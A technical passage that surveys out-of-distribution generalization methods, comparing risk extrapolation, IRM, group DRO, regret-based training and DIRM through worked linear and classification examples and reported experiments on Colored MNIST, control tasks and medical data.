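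The proof first shows that $f_Y$ has equal losses across environments. The label depends on its causes in the same way in every environment, so the expected loss of $f_Y$ at a given input is also the same in every environment. By the equal-noise assumption, this expected loss is the same for all inputs. The loss of $f_Y$ is therefore a constant $c$, however an intervention changes the mix of inputs.

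The second step rules out every other model. Suppose $g$ differs from $f_Y$ at some input $x$. One of the environments is $do(X=x)$, in which every example has this input and the labels follow $f_Y(x)$. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, the loss of $g$ there is greater than $c$. If $g$ has equal losses, its loss is greater than $c$ in every environment, so $f_Y$ is better.

This proof uses a separate environment for every possible input. That means infinitely many environments for a continuous input, and $2^{784}$ even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. The paper offers the theorem only as insight into how equal losses relate to causality.

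With so many environments, equal losses aren't needed to find $f_Y$. The second step shows that every other model has a worst-case loss greater than $c$, so group DRO over the same environments would also find it. Similarly, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* shows that in linear models the causal coefficients minimize the worst squared loss over a sufficiently rich set of environments. ERM may still fail, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer worst-case training to ERM, but not a reason to use negative weights. The result for random shifts is a reason to use them, because with one undisturbed environment and one shifted one, group DRO left a weight of 0.33 on the effect of the label, while the best predictor with equal losses gives it no weight.

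The first step depends heavily on the assumption of equal noise. When the noise is unequal, requiring equal losses can rule out the causal mechanism. Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, prove that for sufficiently general models no loss function gives $f_Y$ the same loss under all interventions. They note that the original work doesn't discuss whether a prediction with equal losses exists.

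*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) creates artificial environments instead of collecting real ones. It reweights the examples of a single dataset and penalizes differences between the losses on the reweighted versions. Under an orthogonality condition and some regularity conditions, the predictor approaches the causal one as the penalty grows. Such conditions are unavoidable. For example, if the inputs and the label are jointly normal, the error of ordinary least squares is independent of the inputs, so its loss stays the same however we reweight the inputs, even if its coefficients are far from causal.

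### When only the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift matters only when a model has too little capacity or data to predict well for every input and has to favour some inputs over others. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* illustrates this with an extreme case, a model that can't tell its inputs apart.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the inputs are costly and the rest are cheap. The model has to name the type of each input, but it can only guess "costly" with a fixed probability $p$. Calling a costly input cheap has a loss of 4, and calling a cheap input costly has a loss of 2. The expected loss is

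$$R_q(p)=4q(1-p)+2(1-q)p=4q+(2-6q)\,p.$$

If $q$ is below 1/3, the loss rises with $p$, so the best choice is always to guess "cheap". If $q$ is above 1/3, the best choice is always to guess "costly".

Let the training environments have costly shares of 0.1 and 0.2. Always guessing "cheap" has losses of 0.4 and 0.8 there. Any other guess raises both, so ERM and group DRO both choose $p=0$. The two losses are equal only if

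$$0.4+1.4p=0.8+0.8p,$$

which gives $p=2/3$. At this value the terms in $q$ cancel, and the loss is 4/3 for every share of costly inputs:

| Share of costly inputs | Always "cheap" (ERM, group DRO) | Equal losses ($p=2/3$) | Always "costly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 0.40 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 (training) | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.60 | 1.33 | 0.20 |

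Equal losses help only if more than a third of the test inputs are costly. For a population like the first training environment, they more than triple the loss. If the share of costly inputs is known, one of the two fixed answers is always at least as good, so a developer who expects mostly costly inputs should guess "costly". The mixed guess protects a developer who has no idea what the share will be, but it leads to a much higher loss if the share stays near its training values.

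MM-REx switches to this solution abruptly. At a strength of $\lambda_{\min}$, its set contains populations whose share of costly inputs ranges from $0.1-0.1|\lambda_{\min}|$ to $0.2+0.1|\lambda_{\min}|$. As long as the upper end is below 1/3, the best worst-case guess is still "cheap", as it is for ERM. The upper end reaches 1/3 at $\lambda_{\min}=-4/3$, and for any stronger extrapolation the best $p$ is 2/3. At the switching point, the lower end is about $-0.03$, a share no population can have. MM-REx therefore gives no protection at $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the strongest extrapolation for which every population in the set is possible.

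The impossible populations are harmless in this example. Replacing the negative shares with zero would leave the solution at $p=2/3$, because the upper end of the set makes guessing "cheap" unattractive. A developer who restricts $\lambda_{\min}$ to valid distributions may therefore gain nothing by doing so.

V-REx changes its guess gradually. Minimizing the summed losses plus $\beta$ times their variance gives

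$$p=\frac23-\frac{12.2}{\beta}\qquad\text{for }\beta>18.3,$$

and $p=0$ for weaker penalties. At $\beta=100$ the model guesses "costly" with probability 0.54. A developer can therefore buy part of the insurance with V-REx, while MM-REx offers all or nothing here.

Group DRO can also produce the mixed guess, but only if the training shares lie on both sides of 1/3. With shares of 0.2 and 0.5, for instance, always guessing "cheap" does badly in the second environment and always guessing "costly" does badly in the first, so the worst-case loss is lowest at $p=2/3$.

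IRM offers no protection in this example because it requires one predictor to be optimal in every training environment, and always guessing "cheap" is optimal in both. More generally, IRM offers no protection under covariate shift. If the label relates to the full input in the same way in every environment, a representation that passes on the full input already meets IRM's constraint, leaving only the ordinary sum of the losses to minimize. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this limitation when they proposed IRM.

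### Combining the two protections

A second toy example in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains both kinds of change. There are three possible inputs, 0, 1 and 2, and two labels. The second environment differs from the first only in the proportions of the labels at input 2. The third differs from the first only in having twice as many examples of input 0 and correspondingly fewer of input 1. Writing $L_0$ and $L_1$ for the average losses at inputs 0 and 1, and $k$ for the probability that moves from one label to the other at input 2, we get

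$$R_2-R_1=k\,\big[\ell(f(2),1)-\ell(f(2),0)\big],\qquad R_3-R_1=P_1(X=0)\,(L_0-L_1).$$

Making the first difference zero forces the model to treat both labels at input 2 as equally likely, which protects against changes in the relationship between input and label. Making the second zero forces it to do equally well at inputs 0 and 1, so changes in their frequencies don't affect the loss. IRM would also predict 50% at input 2, but it would divide limited capacity between inputs 0 and 1 according to how common they are. Requiring equal performance is sensible if the model has merely neglected one of these inputs, but harmful if that input is inherently noisier.

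The paper tests this combination on three variants of Colored MNIST. In each, colour relates to the label differently in the two training environments, as before, and the environments also differ in a second way:

- *Class imbalance* varies the share $p$ of images that show the digits 0 to 4. This also changes how common each label is.
- *Digit imbalance* removes the digits 0 and 5 and varies the share $p$ of images that show 1, 2, 6 or 7.
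- *Colour imbalance* uses two versions of red and two of green, and varies the share $p$ of the first version of each.

At $p=0$, the two training environments share no digits, or no colour versions. With the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM, V-REx had significantly higher test accuracy than IRM on all three variants, averaged over three runs.

One likely reason for IRM's difficulty is that the imbalance reveals which environment an image comes from. With class imbalance at $p=0$, one environment contains only low digits and the other only high ones. A network can infer the environment from the digit's shape and treat colour as 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the environment. The relation between the whole image and the label is then the same in both environments, so a network that uses the whole image can pass IRM's test while following colour. V-REx can still detect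 the problem, because following colour gives an error of 0.20 in one environment and 0.10 in the other.

### The search over 340 settings

V-REx might also have won because the borrowed settings happened to suit it better on these variants. To check this, the paper drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of $p$. They varied the size of the network, the learning rate, the regularization, the length of training, and the strength and timing of the penalty. A run counted as a success if its test accuracy was above 50%, the level of random guessing, and below its training accuracy. The second condition excludes degenerate rules such as "not colour". Under strong imbalance, the results were:

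| Variant | $p$ | Successful settings, V-REx | Successful settings, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

For V-REx, these shares correspond to about 15, 80 and 7 of the 340 settings. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain IRM's failure under strong imbalance, at least within the ranges searched. If more than 0.9% of the settings in these ranges had worked for IRM, a search of this size would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

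The search is much weaker evidence for V-REx. A network with 51% test accuracy counts as a success, while one that read shape perfectly would score 75%. On the colour variant, a developer who picked a setting at random would fail 49 times out of 50. The developer also couldn't find the successful settings by comparing accuracy in the training environments, because networks that follow colour are more accurate there. The success rates also depend on the search ranges, which were wide, with penalty strengths from 100 to a million. A narrower search around good values would have succeeded more often, but the developer would need to know roughly what those values were beforehand.

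The advantage also disappeared at high values of $p$, where IRM succeeded with more settings than V-REx did. The paper attributes this to V-REx learning degenerate rules more often. The search therefore shows that V-REx *can* ignore colour under a strong covariate shift where IRM fails. It does not show that a developer without test data would find settings that achieve this.

### Simulated control tasks

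The paper's reinforcement-learning experiments are a better test of whether V-REx works without such tuning. They use two simulated control tasks. In `walker_walk`, a two-legged figure has to walk, and in `finger_spin`, a mechanical finger has to keep an object spinning. The agent observes a noisy version of the simulator's state. The researchers added a spurious observation, a noise-free copy of one or two of the state's components, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 at test.

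The agents used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and an auxiliary model that predicted the next three rewards given the next three actions. Because the copied components have no noise, they are more useful for predicting rewards than the noisy originals. But a predictor that relies on them has to be fitted to a particular factor, and is wrong when that factor changes.

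V-REx outperformed both ERM and IRM on `walker_walk` and `finger_spin`, averaged over 10 runs on each task. The researchers chose the strength and timing of the penalty on a third task, `cartpole_swingup`, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright. They tried four strengths and three starting times for both V-REx and IRM, then used the selected values on the other two tasks. Unlike the Colored MNIST results, these results therefore didn't depend on tuning to their own test environments. A setting can thus carry over between tasks with the same kind of spurious feature.

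The scaling factor is 1 or 2 in training and 3 in testing, so the experiment fits the assumption that test environments lie further along the same direction. The test distribution is not strictly an extrapolated one, because no weighting of observations scaled by 1 and 2 produces observations scaled by 3. V-REx must have helped by reducing the agent's reliance on the scaled copies, as the causal theorems would lead one to expect, even though these tasks meet few of the theorems' conditions.

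V-REx's advantage over IRM is harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, the inputs also change as the agent's behaviour changes (covariate shift), which favours V-REx, and rewards are less predictable in some situations than in others, which favours IRM. The paper concludes that robustness to covariate shift mattered more than unequal noise. But its experiments didn't vary the two separately, so V-REx may have done better for another reason, such as easier optimization.

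## Unequal noise and hidden causes: when equal losses mislead

The causal theorems in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assume that the label is equally noisy in every environment. Hospital data can easily violate this assumption. If one hospital's diagnoses contain more mistakes than another's, even a perfect reader of scans will disagree with the recorded diagnoses more often there. The model that uses the right features then has unequal losses across hospitals, so a penalty on unequal losses penalizes that model.

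### A noisier label in one environment

Take again one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$ of the label:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

All noises are independent with variance 1, except that $N_Y$ has variance 4 in the second environment. Writing $v$ for the variance of $N_Y$, the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the loss

$$R=(1-a-b)^2+v(1-b)^2+b^2.$$

The two losses differ by $3(1-b)^2$, so they are equal only if $b=1$. Each loss is then $a^2+1$, which is smallest at $a=0$. The best predictor with equal losses is therefore $\hat Y=X_2$, which uses only the effect and ignores the cause.

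| Predictor | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | First environment | Second environment | Test: $N_2$ has variance 9 | Test: $N_Y$ has variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 4.67 | 8.67 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 5.80 | 4.64 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 100 |

In the test columns, the other variances are 1. If $X_2$ becomes noisier, the predictor with equal losses has the highest loss, about twice that of ERM. It has the lowest loss if the label becomes much noisier instead. Risk extrapolation still protects against a larger version of the change seen in training, but it no longer finds the causes of the label.

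A weak effect makes this worse. Suppose that $X_2=0.2\,Y+N_2$. To cancel the influence of $N_Y$, the predictor has to multiply $X_2$ by 5, which also multiplies $N_2$ by 5 and gives a loss of 25 in both environments. The causal predictor has losses of 1 and 4. Requiring strictly equal losses therefore selects a predictor that relies on the wrong feature and has a much higher loss in both training environments. If the second environment had more noise in both $Y$ and $X_2$, no linear predictor would have equal losses.

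The problem also affects classification. Colored MNIST could be changed so that colour contradicts the final label with probability 0.2 in both training environments, and the preliminary label is flipped with probability 0.25 in the first and 0.10 in the second. The shape rule would then have error rates of 0.25 and 0.10, and the colour rule would have 0.20 in both. The shape rule has the lower average error, but the V-REx objective is lower for the colour rule once $\beta$ is above about 9. The colour rule would be wrong on most images in a test environment with reversed colours.

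IRM handles the linear example correctly. It accepts $X_1$ because the best multiple of $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, however noisy the label is. It rejects $X_2$ because the best multiple of $X_2$ is 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second. IRM requires only the *expected* label given its causes to stay the same across environments, while risk extrapolation also requires this of the spread around that expectation.

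### The matching simulations

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains the same analysis for general coefficients and confirms it with simulations on linear tasks that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. The inputs are several causes and several effects of the label, and a method succeeds if its weights match the causal ones, which are zero for the effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights over seven runs, for tasks where the model receives all variables directly. The last column shows a version that subtracts the variance of $Y$ from each loss.

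| Noise that differs between environments | Weights on | IRM | Risk extrapolation | Risk extrapolation, minus $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects | causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| In the effects | effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| In the label | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| In the label | effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

Risk extrapolation and IRM both found the causal weights almost exactly when the noise in the effects differed between environments. But when the noise in the label differed instead, risk extrapolation's error on the effects was nearly 190 times IRM's. An error this large is plausible if some of the effects were weak, because equalizing the losses gives a weak effect a large weight. In a version with the inputs mixed together, the error on the causal weights was 7.76 for risk extrapolation and 0.04 for IRM.

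The paper suggests that ruling out changes to the label's mechanism is not overly restrictive. That is reasonable when the same process produces every label, as in a simulator with a fixed reward, but less so when different doctors or instruments produce them. The paper calls comparing losses fairly across environments with different noise levels an unresolved challenge.

### Subtracting a baseline

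An obvious repair is to subtract from each loss a baseline $r_e$ that reflects how hard environment $e$ is, and to equalize what remains. The result depends on the baseline. For the linear example with unit coefficients:

| Baseline | Values of $r_e$ | Causal predictor after subtraction | $\hat Y=X_2$ after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Variance of $N_Y$ | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
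| Variance of $Y$ | 2, 5 | −1, −1 | −1, −4 |
| Best achievable loss | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 3.2 | 0.5, 0.2 |

The right baseline is the variance of $N_Y$, because it is the causal predictor's loss. But nobody can compute it without knowing the label's mechanism. A developer can sometimes estimate part of it, for example by asking several doctors to label the same scans. Their disagreement measures labelling mistakes, but not the influence of causes that the scans don't show.

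The variance of $Y$ is easy to compute, and subtracting it from the losses works in this example because it exceeds the variance of $N_Y$ by the same amount in both environments. In the paper's simulations, subtracting it failed, and even ruined the results on tasks that risk extrapolation had solved without it. The paper notes that the variance of $Y$ is only an upper bound on the noise in $Y$, but doesn't say which other variances changed in each task. Subtracting the same number from every loss leaves the differences between them unchanged, so for the results to change, the variance of $Y$ must have differed between the environments even in the tasks where the noise in $Y$ did not. Those tasks had no hidden variables, so the difference can only have come from the causes.

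Subtracting this baseline does harm when the variance of a cause changes between environments. Suppose all the noises have variance 1 again, except that $X_1$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The causal predictor has a loss of 1 in both, so it needs no correction. The variance of $Y$ is 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so subtracting it leaves losses of −1 and −4, which looks like a failure of invariance. The useless prediction $\hat Y=0$ has a loss equal to the variance of $Y$ in every environment, so subtraction always leaves it with equal losses of 0.

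### Regret as a baseline

The remaining baseline, the best achievable loss, leads to a method with a theory of its own. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define a model's *regret* in an environment as its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the permitted class achieves there:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_e(f)=R_e(f)-\min_{g}R_e(g).$$

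They propose minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest loss. (This compares a model with the best one for each environment, whereas the regret in Rosenfeld and colleagues' repeated game compares a sequence of predictors with one fixed predictor.)

Their first example shows why this can help. One distribution always produces the number 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose 0.3 or 0.6 as an estimate of both means under squared loss.

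| Estimate | Loss, constant 0.1 | Loss, coin flip | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise. Minimizing the largest loss gives 0.6, because the coin flip has a loss of at least 0.25 for any estimate and therefore dominates the comparison, whereas regret subtracts this unavoidable loss.

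Regret also corrects the levelling down in the example of the two clinics with different shares of older patients. Suppose the lowest possible error rates are 0.3 on older patients and 0.1 on younger ones. Then the good model's losses of 0.22 and 0.24 are the best achievable, and its regrets are zero. The model that is wrong about 30% of all patients has regrets of 0.08 and 0.06, so it no longer looks better.

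But minimizing regret doesn't recover the causal predictor in the linear example, where that predictor's regrets are 0.5 and 3.2. The best achievable loss is too low a baseline there, because the best predictor in each environment uses $X_2$. Minimizing the largest regret gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.68, slightly below ERM's 0.71 but far from the causal predictor's zero. The regret is then 0.07 in both environments. Allowing negative weights on the regrets would change nothing, because the regrets are already equal and the larger one can't fall further. Subtracting the best achievable loss therefore works well when environments differ in difficulty and the same predictor is best in all of them, but it works poorly when the best predictor relies on a spurious feature.

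Agarwal and Zhang point out that one can read IRM as minimizing the pooled loss among models whose regret is small in every training environment. Under that reading, IRM would reject the causal predictor here too. IRM actually accepts it because IRM compares a predictor only with others that use the same features. The causal predictor attains the best losses achievable with $X_1$ alone, which are 1 and 4. The useful baseline is therefore the best loss achievable *from the stable features*, but finding those features is the original problem.

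Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which minimizing the largest regret leads to a poor choice even without a spurious feature. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two environments, and another has slightly more than 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Most developers would choose the second model. But a third model has losses of 0 and 1, which lowers the baseline in the first environment to 0. The largest regrets of the first two models are then 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5, so minimizing the largest regret selects the first. A single specialized model, perhaps one that has overfitted, can distort the baseline in this way.

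In practice, the best achievable loss must be estimated by training a separate model on each environment. The estimate needs held-out data, since memorizing the training data would bring it close to zero in every environment. For bounded losses, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the extra regret from working with $n$ training examples shrinks in proportion to $B/\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest factor by which a test distribution can increase an outcome's probability. Their theory covers only reweightings with non-negative weights, so it doesn't extend to extrapolated distributions. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) studies how to compute this kind of objective and calls regret "excess risk".

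### When a hidden cause influences both input and label

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the label. In a study of heart failure without the patients' ages, for example, age influences both blood pressure and survival. Bellot and van der Schaar (2020), in *Generalization and Invariances in the Presence of Unobserved Confounding* (which also appeared as *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*), argue that risk extrapolation's condition of equal losses is wrong for such data. The causal predictor's error includes the influence of the hidden variable and the noise in the label, so if either changes between environments, the loss does too. Bellot and van der Schaar propose equalizing the *gradients* of the losses instead.

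A small example shows the difference. Let a hidden variable $H$ with variance 1 influence one input and the label:

$$X=H+N_X,\qquad Y=X+H+N_Y.$$

Let $s$ and $v$ be the variances of $N_X$ and $N_Y$. In the first environment $s=1$ and $v=4$, and in the second $s=4$ and $v=1$, so the second hospital has more varied patients and more accurate records. A predictor $bX$ has the loss and the gradient

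$$R=(2-b)^2+s(1-b)^2+v,\qquad \frac{dR}{db}=-2(2-b)-2s(1-b).$$

The causal coefficient is $b=1$, which gives losses of 5 and 2 in the two environments. The losses are equal when $3(1-b)^2=3$, so $b$ is 0 or 2, and $b=2$ has the lower loss. Its loss is 5 in both environments, which is the same as the causal coefficient's in the first and much worse in the second. In a test environment with $s=100$ and $v=1$, the loss would be 101 at $b=2$ and 2 at $b=1$.

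At $b=1$ the gradient is −2 in both environments, and at any other $b$ the two gradients differ. Requiring equal gradients therefore identifies the causal coefficient. IRM doesn't, because it requires a gradient of zero, which occurs at $b=1.5$ in one environment and $b=1.2$ in the other. With a hidden confounder, a gradient of zero means that the predictor is exploiting the confounder, to a degree that varies with $s$.

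Bellot and van der Schaar prove the general version for models in which the hidden variables and the noise add to the effects of the inputs, and only the noise in the inputs changes between environments. The gradient at the causal solution is an average of the input times the prediction error. The noise in the inputs is independent of that error, so it contributes nothing to the average. The hidden variables and the label's noise contribute the rest, and they are the same in every environment, so the gradient is too. If only one solution has equal gradients across environments, it is the causal one.

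These conditions exclude a change in the label's noise, although the argument against equal losses relies partly on such a change. In the example with $H$, equal gradients still work when this noise changes because $N_Y$ doesn't affect $X$. In the example at the start of this section, $N_Y$ does affect an input, $X_2$. The gradients with respect to the weight on $X_2$ differ by $6(1-b)$, so equal gradients require $b=1$ and select $\hat Y=X_2$, as equal losses do. Letting the method discard an input first would not help, because $X_1$ alone would then also satisfy the condition, but $X_2$ alone does so with a lower average loss (1 against 2.5). Equal gradients therefore solve the problem of unequal noise only if no input is an effect of the label.

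### How DIRM compares with equal losses

Bellot and van der Schaar call their method DIRM. It adds to the average loss a penalty on differences between the environments' gradients. They illustrate it with simulated data from two environments:

$$X_2=-H+E_2,\qquad Y=X_2+3H+E_Y,\qquad X_1=Y+X_2+E_1.$$

The noises $E_1$ and $E_2$ have variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while $H$ and $E_Y$ always have variance 1. The causal predictor gives $X_1$ a weight of 0 and $X_2$ a weight of 1.

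| Method | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 |
| ERM | 0.91 | −1.02 |
| IRM | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| DIRM | 0.01 | 0.95 |

DIRM is closest to the causal weights, and ERM and IRM even have the wrong sign on $X_2$. The table is weaker evidence against equal losses than it looks, however. The causal predictor's error is $3H+E_Y$, whose variance is 10 in both environments, so its losses *are* equal. With weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, the difference between the two losses is

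$$R_2-R_1=(1-2b_1-b_2)^2+b_1^2,$$

which is zero only at the causal weights. Perfect equality would therefore find the causal predictor here despite the hidden confounder, in line with the result of Wang, Hu and colleagues for random shifts.

Risk extrapolation missed the causal predictor because the losses differ so little near it. Under these equations, the losses at the weights it found are 6.92 and 6.95, which are almost equal and about a third lower than the causal predictor's 10. The remaining gap of 0.03 is hard to detect with a finite penalty or a finite sample. The loss difference depends on the square of the distance from the causal weights, while the gradient difference is proportional to the distance, so a penalty on gradients remains informative much closer to the solution. This is a practical advantage of DIRM, though not the one that motivated it.

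Bellot and van der Schaar don't always aim for the causal predictor, which can do badly when hidden variables or the label's own noise shift. In further simulations, they shifted the mean of the noise in an input, the hidden variable or the noise in the label. That mean was 0 in one training environment, 1 in the other and as much as 5 at test, so the test environments continued the shift seen in training. DIRM's error stayed stable in all three cases, whereas the causal predictor's was stable only when the input noise shifted.

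### The bound over extrapolated distributions

DIRM also has a connection to MM-REx. Writing $\bar R$ for the average of the $m$ losses, we can rearrange the closed form of MM-REx to

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=\bar R(f)+(1+m|\lambda_{\min}|)\Big(\max_eR_e(f)-\bar R(f)\Big).$$

Bellot and van der Schaar bound the last bracket by using gradients. A linear model whose parameters are all zero predicts zero, so its squared loss in each environment is the mean of $Y^2$ there. As the parameters move away from zero, the losses can drift apart only as fast as their gradients differ. If every parameter stays between $-W$ and $W$, this gives

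$$\max_eR_e-\bar R\;\le\;2W\,G+\Big|\max_e\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]-\overline{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}\Big|,$$

where $G$ is the largest difference between one environment's gradient and the average gradient, and the bar over the last term denotes the average over environments.

The bound has two limitations. No choice of model can reduce its second term. In the first example of this section, the mean of $Y^2$ is 2 in one environment and 5 in the other, so this term is 1.5, which the bound multiplies by $1+m|\lambda_{\min}|$. The other limitation is that $G$ covers every permitted value of the parameters, so it is not enough for the gradients to agree at the end of training.

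Computing such a quantity for a deep network is intractable, so DIRM evaluates the gradients only at the current parameters. Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge that this weakens the link between the bound and the algorithm. They also tried averaging over a grid of parameter values, from a quarter to four times the current ones, which changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on their three medical tasks.

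Another gap is that the printed algorithm penalizes differences between the squared lengths of the gradients, not between the gradients themselves. When ERM has minimized the average loss of two equally weighted environments, their gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions, so the penalty is zero. With exact losses, the printed objective would therefore return the ERM solution. DIRM's reported results differ clearly from ERM's, even in experiments with two environments, so the difference must come from how training proceeds or from details of the code, neither of which the theory explains.

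### Medical tests

Bellot and van der Schaar compared the methods on three medical tasks. They chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments, so the comparison doesn't depend on access to the test data. In all three tasks, guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Pneumonia, test accuracy (%) | Parkinson's disease, test accuracy (%) | Heart-failure survival, test accuracy (%) |
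|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.7 | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Group DRO | 53.0 | 69.9 | 75.2 |
| IRM | 58.6 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| Risk extrapolation | 57.7 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| DIRM | 63.1 | 72.4 | 77.6 |

The pneumonia task uses chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from a medical centre in Guangzhou. In the two training environments, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases came from the American source, but at test only 10% did. A network can therefore do well in training by recognizing the source of the image. The task resembles Colored MNIST, but with real images, and the results follow a similar pattern. ERM falls from 91.6% accuracy in training to near chance at test, while DIRM is 7 points less accurate than ERM in training but 10 points more accurate at test. DIRM beats risk extrapolation by 5.4 points, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 points over ten runs. Both are still far from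 clinically useful. The image also reveals its own source, so the task is closer to a spurious-feature problem than to a hidden-cause problem.

For Parkinson's disease, the networks learned from recordings of numbers, words and sentences, with 120 examples of each, and classified 168 vowel recordings from new patients. Risk extrapolation and DIRM both improved on ERM by the same amount, almost 10 points, so this result gives no reason to prefer equal gradients over equal losses.

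The survival task tests hidden confounding most directly. The researchers took five studies of heart failure and deleted the patients' ages, which were related to survival and to other predictors such as blood pressure. They trained on four studies and tested on the fifth, using each study as the test set once. Risk extrapolation was no better than ERM, while DIRM was a modest 2.2 points better, with standard deviations of about 1 point for both.

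They also checked whether DIRM finds the same important variables in different data. They fitted one-layer models to 100 random pairs of heart-failure studies and compared the ten most influential variables in each. About six variables recurred in 80 of the 100 runs with DIRM, compared with about four for ERM.

DIRM is as sensitive to the timing of its penalty as V-REx and IRM are. On the X-rays, its test accuracy was 54.1% when the penalty increased after two passes through the data, 63.8% after six and 58.2% after twelve. The corresponding figures for risk extrapolation were 55.3%, 60.6% and 54.7%. Bad timing can thus remove nearly all of DIRM's advantage over ERM. Bellot and van der Schaar say that having to fix the timing in advance could seriously limit DIRM's practical use. They also concede that its guarantees depend on unobservable properties of the training data, since it generally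 protects only against kinds of shift that those data contain.

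## Extrapolating penalties, gradients and quantiles

MM-REx can extrapolate losses because each loss is an average over an environment's examples. The same method works for other such averages. One candidate is the IRMv1 penalty, which can be close to zero for a model that relies on spurious features.

### Why a low loss hides a failure of invariance

IRMv1 penalizes the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the output factor $w$. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that this gradient must be small whenever the loss is small, whichever features the model uses. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that its gradient changes by at most $L$ when $w$ changes by 1. A step against the gradient, of length $1/L$ times the gradient, then lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient divided by $2L$.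 Since the loss can't fall below zero,

$$0\;\le\;R_e-\frac{|\nabla_wR_e|^2}{2L},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\nabla_wR_e|^2\le 2L\,R_e.$$

For example, let $Y$ have variance 1, and let the model predict $\hat Y=X_2$, where $X_2$ is the label plus independent noise of variance $s$. Its loss is $s$ and its gradient is $2s$. If $s$ is 0.01 and 0.02 in the two training environments, the IRMv1 penalties are 0.0004 and 0.0016, which are too small to have much effect on training. In a test environment with $s=4$, the loss is 4 and the penalty is 64.

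The theorem also explains why long ERM training brought the IRMv1 penalty close to zero in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because a network that has memorized its training images has almost no loss. The bound is much weaker when the loss is large. Before memorization starts, a network that classifies by colour in Colored MNIST is wrong on 15% of the training images, so the penalty can still detect its reliance on colour.

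### A penalty that can be extrapolated

Yoshida and Slavakis extrapolate the penalty to imitate more varied training environments, but the IRMv1 penalty squares the average gradient instead of averaging over examples. A weighted sum of penalties therefore generally differs from the penalty in an environment mixed with the same weights. For example, if the gradients in two environments are 1 and −1, both penalties are 1, but an equal mixture of the environments has a gradient of 0 and therefore no penalty.

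Their solution is to square each example's gradient before averaging:

$$J_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x),y)\big|^2\Big]\;\ge\;|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e|^2.$$

The difference between the two sides is the variance of the gradient across examples. $J_e$ is an ordinary average, so we can extrapolate it as MM-REx extrapolates losses, or penalize its variance as V-REx does. This gives two objectives:

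$$\text{mm-IRMv1:}\quad\sum_eR_e+\gamma\Big[(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eJ_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eJ_e\Big],$$

$$\text{v-IRMv1:}\quad\sum_eR_e+\gamma\Big[\sum_eJ_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(J_1,\dots,J_m)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the whole penalty, as in IRMv1.

The upper bound that replaces the penalty isn't zero for the right predictor. On Colored MNIST, a perfect shape reader with the right confidence has an IRMv1 penalty of 0 but a $J_e$ of 0.23 in every environment. A constant prediction of 50% has a $J_e$ of 0, so the new penalty favours predictions with little confidence.

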